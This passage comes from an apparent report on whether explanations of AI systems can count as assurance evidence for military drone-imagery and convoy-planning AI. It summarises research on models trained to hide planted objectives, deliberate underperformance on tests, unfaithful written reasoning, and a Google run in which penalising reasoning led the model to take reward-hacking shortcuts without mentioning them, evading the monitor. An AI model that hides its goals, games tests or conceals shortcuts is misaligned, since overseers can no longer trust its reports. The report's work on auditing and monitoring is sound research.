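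Few studies directly test faithfulness on military imagery. Klotz and colleagues cite a review of roughly 200 studies of explanations for aerial and satellite images, only 16 of which measured the quality of the explanations. Their own analysis covers scenes labelled by land use, where hiding one patch of a large field changes little and LIME tends to spread its scores evenly. For such images, they found measures based on randomisation and on robustness to small changes more dependable than deletion tests. LIME might do better on drone video, where a target such as a truck is compact. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies LIME to underwater sonar images, but planted-cue tests in that field are hard to find.

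### Models readable by design

If heat maps are hard to trust, a programme could choose a model that doesn't need them. Krishna and colleagues list decision trees, rule lists and models that compare an input with stored examples, but add that deep networks are often more accurate. For images, how much accuracy is lost depends on the design. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained a network to predict named attributes first, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then choose the species from those attributes alone. The best version identified about 80% of birds correctly, against about 82.5% for an ordinary network, and there was no loss of accuracy on knee X-rays.

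A vehicle recogniser of this kind might report wheels, a cargo bed and no gun, then classify the vehicle as a civilian truck. An analyst could check each attribute against the frame. But someone would first have to label these attributes in thousands of frames. The part of the network that detects wheels would also be as opaque as before, and might be relying on the ruts behind them.

A cheaper option is to leave the network opaque but restrict what it receives. Shaya's experiments show the cost of cutting away everything outside a square around the vehicle:

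| Test | Whole image | Vehicle square only |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, ten military vehicles | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Newer dataset, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 87.3% |
| Newer dataset, new scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% |

The network lost up to 3.5 percentage points on familiar ground and gained eight on new ground. It never receives the fields beyond the square, so no heat map is needed to show that it ignores them. This guarantee is partial because the square still contains plenty of ground. In the newer dataset, the square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box was only 45. The drone aid already draws boxes, so its contractor could try this with an afternoon or two of retraining. However, an accuracy of 30.8% is still far too low for the network to be fielded.

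### Explanations in the presence of an enemy

People can manipulate explanations to look reassuring while the model does something else. An assurance case therefore shouldn't count a normal-looking heat map as evidence that nobody has interfered with the image or the network. Faithfulness results from friendly test data, like accuracy results, may not hold when an enemy is trying to deceive the system. If deception is among the hazards, the system needs a safeguard that the enemy would have to defeat separately, such as a second sensor, and the programme should protect the explanation software as carefully as the recogniser.

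### Which assurance levels the evidence could support

The evidence is good enough for developers looking for defects, where DO-330 requires no qualification and the ordinary trials still follow.

It might also support filing heat maps as evidence for a single objective while still flying every trial. That use would need the lowest qualification level, TQL-5. The contractor would have to show that the maps change when the network's weights do, and that they reveal faults planted in this recogniser without raising too many false alarms on fault-free copies. The check should cover the version that flies, because a heat map's faithfulness could be lost in the move from the development computer to the aircraft's hardware. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) requires developers to ensure that performance guarantees survive the same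 move.

To cancel trials because of the maps, at TQL-4, however, the contractor would need to know how often the maps miss a fault. The published experiments planted only three kinds of cue, none of them in drone video. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% would take 59 representative seeded faults with no misses, by the arithmetic for failure-free testing. Given the false alarms in the 2022 study, even that result would probably mean little unless the maps also showed no faults in sound networks.

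A heat map used as the safeguard keeping the drone aid at index 2 would need index 1 evidence. No published evidence comes close to that standard, or to supporting an automatic filter on the aid's labels. Restricting the network's input is more promising at these levels, because an engineer can verify by ordinary code review that the pixels outside the square never reach the network. That would justify credit for one narrow claim about distant ground, but trials would still have to cover the mud under the wheels.

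## Whether network internals and written reasoning can serve as evidence

An engineer can crop the drone aid's images because the engineer knows in advance which pixels the aid does not need. It is harder to restrict the inputs of a language model that helps with planning. Suppose a headquarters uses one to read patrol reports, intelligence summaries and the drone aid's accepted labels, and to recommend a road for the next day's convoy. Any sentence in those documents might matter. The model could also have a defect that no single document would reveal, such as recommending whichever road the commander seems to prefer.

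The planning assistant could get people killed with a bad recommendation, so by the same reasoning as for the drone aid, it belongs at index 2 of MIL-STD-882E at best. Attribution methods can score words much as they score pixels, but language model developers also use two newer kinds of explanation. They read the network's internal activity, or the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

### Probes, features, circuits and interventions

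A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activations *h* and computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A developer could collect activations from conversations in which the commander had revealed a preference and from others in which the commander had not, then fit *w* and *b* to tell them apart. If the probe also works on new conversations, the network contains information about the commander's preference. The network may still ignore that information when it recommends a road.

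A probe finds only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find a network's concepts without a list. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each *d* is a pattern of activations called a feature, and each *a* is how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps most of the *a* values at zero. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most and names the feature, for example "road closures".

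Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, describes a further step called circuit tracing, which identifies features and then works out the circuits through which they interact to produce an output. Its *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* said that this took a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words, and warned that the tools can produce artefacts that do not reflect the model. The planning assistant would read thousands of words at a time, although AI agents can now do some of the tracing.

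To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers change it. They can remove the feature from the activations *h*, which gives *h* − *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, or steer the network by pushing the activations in a chosen direction *v*, which gives *h* + α*v*. If removing a "commander's preference" feature changes the recommended road, and removing other features of similar strength does not, the recommendation depended on the commander's preference. Changing features gives better evidence than a probe because it tests cause and effect. However, a large change can put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, much as deleting pixels creates images unlike any in the training data.

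The same approach works on image networks. A developer could look for a unit in the drone aid that responds to mud, switch that unit off and count how many labels change.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Several teams have tested whether sparse autoencoders find anything useful. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that the autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also require little compute, and that the team was giving basic research on autoencoders a lower priority because of this and parallel work. A military developer would also want detection to work on unfamiliar prompts, since prompts written in a war will differ from those written in an exercise.

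*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on other tasks. Autoencoders at first looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, another form of the mud problem, but simple methods did about as well.

Those comparisons measure how useful the features are. It is harder to check whether they are the right ones, because nobody has a list of the concepts in a real network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, yet still explained about 71% of the variance, a measure of how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. A contractor could truthfully report the 71% in an assurance case despite having missed more than nine-tenths of the true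 features. The method may work better on real networks, but nobody can calculate what percentage of the true features it recovers from them.

Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to test every finding against an explicit alternative. A programme office could ask for the same random-weight check on these methods as on heat maps.

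### Reading individual neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons, the individual units in a network, seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an early image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

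In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to find the original examples. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata explains the cat-and-car neuron as a response to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the audits as preliminary, and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

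The claim about image networks matters most for the drone aid. Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in the old network's last layer were easy to interpret after ordinary changes to its architecture, compared with almost none before. If this holds for vehicle recognisers, a contractor might be able to build one whose neurons an engineer can interpret.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more formally on a different language model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict when the neuron would fire. It was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. Random text is an easy comparison, since a passage about road closures is easier to tell apart from a recipe than from a traffic report. In a more demanding test, the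 researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires on unrelated prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

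Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A developer who switches off one "commander's preference" neuron and gets the same recommendation therefore can't conclude that the preference had no effect, because other neurons may represent it too.

According to Newsroom America's summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's optimistic essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure need not conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what one neuron does explains little about how a million neurons jointly produce a recommendation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that circuits traced through neurons are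 as sparse as those traced through sparse autoencoders, but a sparse circuit can still contain many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation of a single answer would therefore get longer as models grow.

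All these studies measure how readable the parts of a network are. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% is 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands. A defect could also lie in the way well-understood neurons combine. A safety auditor would want to know how often someone who reads the neurons misses a defect.

### Audits of models with planted defects

Measuring how often audits miss defects requires planting known defects in a model. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored its answers, then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams audited the model without being told the objective, and three found it. With one miss in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from under 1% to 81%. All four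 teams audited the same model, so the result concerns only one defect, and the same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could run thousands of audits. They planted 14 behaviours in separate versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. Several of these behaviours would worry a military buyer, including subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, agreeing with users who are wrong, and inventing citations. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which produced 56 models.

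The auditing agent could always chat with the model under test. It also had one other tool at a time, and it made 16 attempts to audit each model with each tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools available to the auditing agent | Found the behaviour | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as raw text | 58.0% | 42.0% |
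| Chat, and a helper model that has the target write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Chat, and a helper model that supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Chat, and steering of the activations towards honesty | 22.3% | 77.7% |

None of the three best tools uses the network's internals. Tools that read or change those internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on models with the more effective training against admissions. Steering towards honesty was harmful overall because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

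Access to a model's internals sometimes helped the agent find behaviours it would otherwise have missed. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In other cases, the agent failed to use the evidence it had. When a sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming tests in a model that cheats on such tests, the agent kept asking general questions about code.

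The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger auditor might do better. But the scoring was generous, since the agent could submit nine wrong guesses alongside a right one without penalty. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would raise false alarms on sound models.

Even a perfect score would justify only a modest claim. If the agent had found the behaviour in all 56 models, and the models were independent, the result would exclude a miss rate above 5.2% at 95% confidence, using the formula for failure-free testing. But the 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours. If the behaviours are the independent trials, a perfect score would exclude only miss rates above 19% at the same confidence.

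Examining a model's internals may still be worthwhile where questioning the model fails. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which auditors who could only query the models could not identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. Such deliberate underperformance would also undermine trials, because the planning assistant could behave differently in a trial than in use.

### Planted defects and natural ones

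A programme office has to worry about defects that nobody planted. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that the way a defect is planted affects how easy it is to find. They examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general abilities, and their scores on a test of conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's.

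Wang and colleagues then retrained the original model to follow the same rules by a gentler method. They tried nine tools on both sets of models, including the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a network into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, it again worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original. Training on documents about a behaviour can instead make the behaviour easier to detect, because it leaves traces in the activations. Published miss rates could therefore overstate or understate how often tools miss natural defects.

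Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. They had an AI investigator pick out unexpected behaviour rather than planting it themselves. The investigator then edited the prompt and measured whether the behaviour changed across 30 new responses.

In one case, a model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

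These experiments gave Karvonen and colleagues a large set of edits with known effects. They asked a second AI agent to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour, first from the conversation alone and then with a tool for reading the model's activations. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. All three had helped in earlier exercises with planted defects, but none improved the predictions here, even after another AI system spent a night trying to improve how the agent used them.

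The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link only 0.6% of the time. For the planning assistant, such a tool might report "commander's preference" and "northern road" without showing whether one led to the other.

The experiment excluded interventions, because an agent that could change the model could have measured the answer instead of predicting it. It therefore tests whether reading activations is enough, but does not show how well a developer could do by switching features off. The experiment also suggests a cheaper check. The developer of the planning assistant can run the model 30 times with and without the sentence in which the commander mentions a preference, and count how often the recommendation changes.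 Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one or two dollars. The check is the text equivalent of filming the same trucks on wet and dry ground, and does not require anyone to establish first that an explanation is faithful.

### Tests of written reasoning

Written reasoning is easier to obtain than activations, and people can follow it without technical training. The planning assistant might write that the convoy should go north because the southern road has a damaged bridge and the northern road, though longer, is clear. A staff officer could then check whether the bridge is damaged. But the reasoning comes from the same network as the answer, and it may leave out the factor that decided that answer.

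Researchers usually measure this by planting a hint. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers put a multiple-choice question to a model and recorded its answer. They then asked the question again with an added sentence in which a Stanford professor favours a different answer, chosen at random. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint has probably influenced it, and the test is whether its reasoning mentions the hint:

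mention rate = switches whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer.

Suppose the hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions the professor in 80 of those cases. The mention rate is 40%, and someone relying on the written reasoning would miss the hint's influence in the other 120.

The rate can overstate or understate faithfulness. Reasoning can include the professor's name even if the name did not affect it, so a word search may count too many cases as faithful. Reasoning can also be faithful without mentioning the hint, as the paper's title says.

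*Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that altered the written reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rephrasing it. If inserting a serious mistake into a step does not change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that step. The results varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good score on exam questions would not carry over to convoy planning.

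*Lie to Me* also reviews a test of three models trained to reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1. Their reasoning was substantially more faithful than that of ordinary models, but the test used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. Related work distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, or how well a reader can use the reasoning to detect a problem. Reasoning that contains only accurate statements can still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor. There is some evidence that a model's full internal reasoning is more faithful than the version shown to users, so an investigator should ask which version the system's logs contain.

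Hint tests may give too favourable a picture in general. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for improving explanations that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on a broader set of benchmark questions. Their own search of ordinary conversations found unfaithful reasoning that no one had planted. A hint is a single, known sentence, whereas the planning assistant might be influenced by the order of the reports or the rank of the person asking.

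### The penalty on written reasoning at Google

Training can also change how much the reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task, such as by writing code that passes the tests but does not work.

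Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives these figures for a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

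Together, the last two figures suggest a larger change than either does alone. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone reading the reasoning would then miss roughly four times as many shortcuts as before.

In a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change in the other run. Writing about shortcuts increased the penalty, and the easiest way for training to reduce it was to change the writing. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

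### Why the evidence can expire

Suppose a contractor tests the planning assistant in March and finds that its reasoning mentions 90% of planted hints. In June the contractor retrains it to write shorter and more confident recommendations. If the retraining also scores the reasoning, the June model may mention far fewer hints while its recommendations stay as accurate as before. Accuracy trials would not detect the difference, so the hint test has to be repeated.

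Retraining a network can stop the tools for reading its internals from working, because it changes the activations that a probe's weights and an autoencoder's dictionary were fitted to. Some findings may still hold, since Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that further training reuses the functions that neurons already had. But a contractor would have to show that a particular probe still works on the retrained network.

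Retraining meant to remove a fault can hide it instead. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and found that most appear to conceal the knowledge rather than remove it. Similarly, if the contractor trained the planning assistant to stop deferring to commanders, the tendency might remain but no longer show up on the old test for deference. The assistant's internals could then be more informative than its behaviour, since examining neurons helped to reveal the hidden knowledge in Shone and Dunlap's study.

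Evidence can become outdated even if the model does not change. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody could measure this at its release because the benchmark did not exist yet. An assessor who had accepted that model's reasoning as evidence would have had to reopen the case.

The rule that each retrained network counts as a changed tool also suits the planning assistant. The contractor should also record whether any stage of training rewarded or penalised the assistant's written reasoning, because a tester may not be able to tell from the reasoning alone.

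### How much a clean audit is worth

Network internals and written reasoning are both good enough as explanations for developers looking for defects. As with heat maps, this use needs no tool qualification as long as the usual tests follow, and a false lead wastes only time. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, although they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Written reasoning takes even less effort to use. For example, a developer can find a defect in a minute by reading that the assistant chose a road "because the colonel wants it".

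Showing that a defect is absent is much harder. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the planning assistant has a serious hidden defect, and let *m* be the auditor's miss rate. If auditors never raise false alarms on sound models, the probability that a defect remains after a clean audit is

π*m* / (π*m* + 1 − π).

With an invented starting probability of 20%, the result depends almost entirely on the miss rate:

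| Auditor's miss rate | Probability that a defect remains after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 77.8% (average across tools on AuditBench's hardest models) | 16.3% |
| 42.0% (AuditBench's best tool, all models) | 9.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% |

A clean audit with the best tool therefore halves the risk, but a clean audit of a model that resembles the hardest cases barely changes it. False alarms would make a clean result even weaker evidence. The table's figures also depend on natural defects being as easy to find as planted ones, which Karvonen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt.

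A contractor might reasonably file an intervention as evidence for one narrow claim, such as that the commander's stated preference does not affect the choice of road, while still running every trial. This use corresponds to the lowest qualification level, TQL-5. The contractor should support the claim by rerunning the model with the preference deleted and with it reversed, and by showing that the intervention detects reliance on the preference in a copy of the model trained to rely on it. Using an audit to justify cancelling trials corresponds to TQL-4, and the contractor would need to know how often the audit misses the kinds of defect those trials would have caught. No published study provides that miss rate for a planning assistant.

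Software or a staff officer could also monitor the assistant's written reasoning during operation and, as a safeguard, stop any recommendation that seems to rest on something improper. If the programme relied on this monitor to keep the assistant at index 2, the monitor would need index 1 evidence, as would a heat map in the same role. In Google's run, the reasoning left out 11.2% of shortcuts at the start and more than three times that share after the penalty. A monitor that saw only the reasoning would probably miss most of the unmentioned shortcuts, and the failure limit at IEC 61508's lowest integrity level is 10%. The run was small and didn't involve planning, so its figures are only a rough guide.

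As with heat maps, ruling out a miss rate above 5% would require detecting all of 59 representative planted defects. The contractor would also need defect-free copies of the model to measure false alarms, and ways to plant defects without otherwise harming the model. Each time the model is retrained, the contractor would have to show that the results still hold or repeat the tests.

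## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

Even if the drone aid's heat maps passed every faithfulness test, an analyst might make worse decisions with them than without them. Those tests compare a map with the network and don't measure how a busy analyst uses the map.

A faithful saliency map can increase an analyst's trust in a wrong label. For example, if the map correctly shows that the network labelled a farmer's truck military because of its high chassis rather than the mud on it, the analyst may accept the label. Reading the map also takes time. An analyst who checks 100 vehicles an hour has 36 seconds for each, and ten seconds on the map takes more than a quarter of that. After several hundred correct labels, the analyst may stop reading the maps.

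### Appropriate reliance and its two error rates

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Two rates measure how far people fall short:

acceptance of wrong outputs = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

rejection of right outputs = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to discard their outputs despite evidence that they are reliable.

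In the running example, the analyst catches 60% of the wrong labels. If the analyst also rejects 1% of the right labels, then out of 10,000 labels the analyst accepts 80 wrong ones and rejects 98 right ones. That makes 178 mistakes, slightly fewer than the 200 the aid makes alone. If the analyst rejected 2% of the right labels, the total would be 276, and the aid would be more accurate with nobody checking it. The analyst and the unchecked aid make the same number of mistakes when the analyst rejects about 1.2% of the right labels.

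Heat maps could make the analyst warier of every label, right or wrong. If 200 of 10,000 labels were wrong, and the analyst went from catching 60% of them to 70% but from rejecting 1% of the right labels to 3%, 20 fewer wrong labels would pass and 196 more right ones would be lost. That might be a good trade if a rejection only prompts a second look, but a bad one if it removes a real military vehicle from a patrol's map. Reporting only the catch rate would make the heat maps look like a success in both cases.

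### The DARPA programme, 2017 to 2021

DARPA's programme is the largest defence effort to find out whether explanations help. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe its goal as AI that end users could understand and appropriately trust. Eleven teams developed explanation techniques and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. About 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies. Some 10,800 of them worked unsupervised, often on crowdsourcing websites, and researchers guided the other 1,900.

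DARPA originally planned to have the teams compete on one of two common problems, but decided it would learn more from a wide range of tasks. The 12,700 participants were therefore spread across many small experiments with different tasks and measures, so no single effect size summarises the results.

Turek, the programme's manager, listed its main lessons in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in July 2021. Users preferred AI that explained its decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The mental effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. For the drone aid, a map could be most useful when the aid is wrong, but an analyst has little spare attention and may easily recognise most of the vehicles without a map. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) concluded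 that explanations need to be closely tailored to their scenario, so a good result with one display is weak evidence that another will work.

One of the programme's experiments, reported by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, compared types of explanation. In it, 124 people studied an AI-controlled tank that chose which of four areas to attack in a simple game. One group received no explanation. The others received heat maps of what the AI was responding to, bar charts of the rewards it expected, or both. After 14 decisions, participants described how the AI worked, and only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none. In every group, participants' success at predicting the tank's next move varied widely from one decision to the next and showed no sign of improving with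 practice.

Asking people to predict an AI's behaviour is a common but sometimes misleading test of whether they understand it. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues tested 69 participants with a different measure, loss in value, which reflects how much worse the predicted action would have been according to the AI's own scoring. A simple count of correct predictions treats the AI's close second choice and its worst option as equally wrong, although someone who picks the second choice has understood more. Even a good score doesn't show that the person can catch the AI's errors. In another DARPA study, explanations by example helped radiologists predict an algorithm's conclusions about a collapsed lung, and the radiologists were better at predicting those conclusions than at diagnosing the condition themselves.

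### What the pooled experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from civilian work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are in units of Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

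| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in experiments where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, in experiments where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of +0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone. But people with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI. The +0.64 figure may be inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people.

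In one experiment, people alone identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and the two together with 90%. On another task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. A drone aid that is right 98% of the time may well be more accurate than an analyst with 36 seconds, which would make this case more like the hotel reviews, where the AI did better alone.

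Adding an explanation made no statistically significant difference to these results, but the experiments varied so much that they could easily have hidden a modest benefit. The researchers also did not record whether the explanations were faithful. Most experiments measured overall accuracy, whereas a few rare, serious errors matter most in a safety case. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping a person in the process to catch such errors can be worthwhile, even if average accuracy falls.

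In an earlier meta-analysis, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) compared explained and unexplained AI more directly. People did better with an explained AI than on their own, but no better than people who received the AI's predictions without explanation. A contractor who shows that analysts improve with an aid and its heat maps may therefore have shown only that the aid's predictions help.

Such comparisons are scarcer than the amount of research on explanations suggests. In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed how researchers evaluate explainable recommendation systems. It sorted their methods into case studies, comparative evaluations, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. Researchers strongly favoured checking that a system was built to their specification over checking that it worked as intended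 in the real world. For the drone aid, that would mean confirming that the software calculates Grad-CAM correctly without testing whether analysts catch more errors. Recommendation is quite a different task from target recognition, so the balance may differ in defence research. CSET advises governments to invest in evaluation standards and in people who can judge the quality of evaluations.

### When explanations helped

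The most encouraging result for heat maps comes from industrial and medical inspection. The 2024 paper *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* describes two experiments in which experts did their normal kind of work using the same AI with or without heat maps. Factory workers checked electronic products for defects, and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory task and 4.7 points in the X-ray task.

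These tasks resemble the analyst's in that experts inspect still images and know what a fault looks like. A map that highlights a speck on a circuit board shows a worker where to look, and the worker can then see whether the speck is a defect. But the drone aid has already drawn a box around the truck, so its map adds less information about location. The circuit boards also had not been disguised, as a truck might be.

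Other studies suggest that how people work with an explanation matters as much as its content. After their inconclusive comparison, Dodge and colleagues adapted the US Army's after-action review, a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. One group predicted the AI's move in a strategy game before seeing it, then described what the AI had done and why. A second group had the same explanations but did not follow the procedure. The first group filed an average of 13.2 problem reports per person, compared with 6.3 in the second. The first group also found more of the AI's ten known reasoning flaws, and a higher share of its reports were correct.

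Both groups had explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that having explanations helps more than having none. Participants also had time to write down their answers, so the findings would apply much better to a weekly session in which analysts review the aid's past errors than to a live video feed.

Another DARPA study, *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021), found that explanations given after a decision had only a small effect on whether people learned to choose the better drone for a mission. It suggests giving explanations before the person decides. For the drone aid, this could mean showing the map before the analyst accepts or rejects the label, but a map shown too early could influence where the analyst looks. If analysts have to record a first impression before seeing the label and the map, they at least have an independent opinion to compare with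 them.

The nearest evidence from intelligence work is *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph by a researcher at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It describes experiments in which people counted items, such as four-door sedans in an image or particular features in a text, with help from what they took to be an AI. Some received only its answer, while others received a table of results from six statistical models, with instructions for working out which model fitted best. Experienced professionals were more accurate with the table. When they could choose how much explanation to receive, they were also more accurate, whichever version they chose, and disliked the AI less.

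The experiment used invented AI output, so the table could not have given anyone insight into a real model. Perhaps working out the best model made people concentrate. People who received the fuller explanation also said they relied more on the AI, but their answers showed they did not. A programme office therefore shouldn't accept a questionnaire about trust as evidence of how analysts behave.

### Experiments on aircraft identification

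Very few experiments use military tasks, and even fewer use military personnel. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the tail, practised five times and then did ten timed trials. After each answer, most received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

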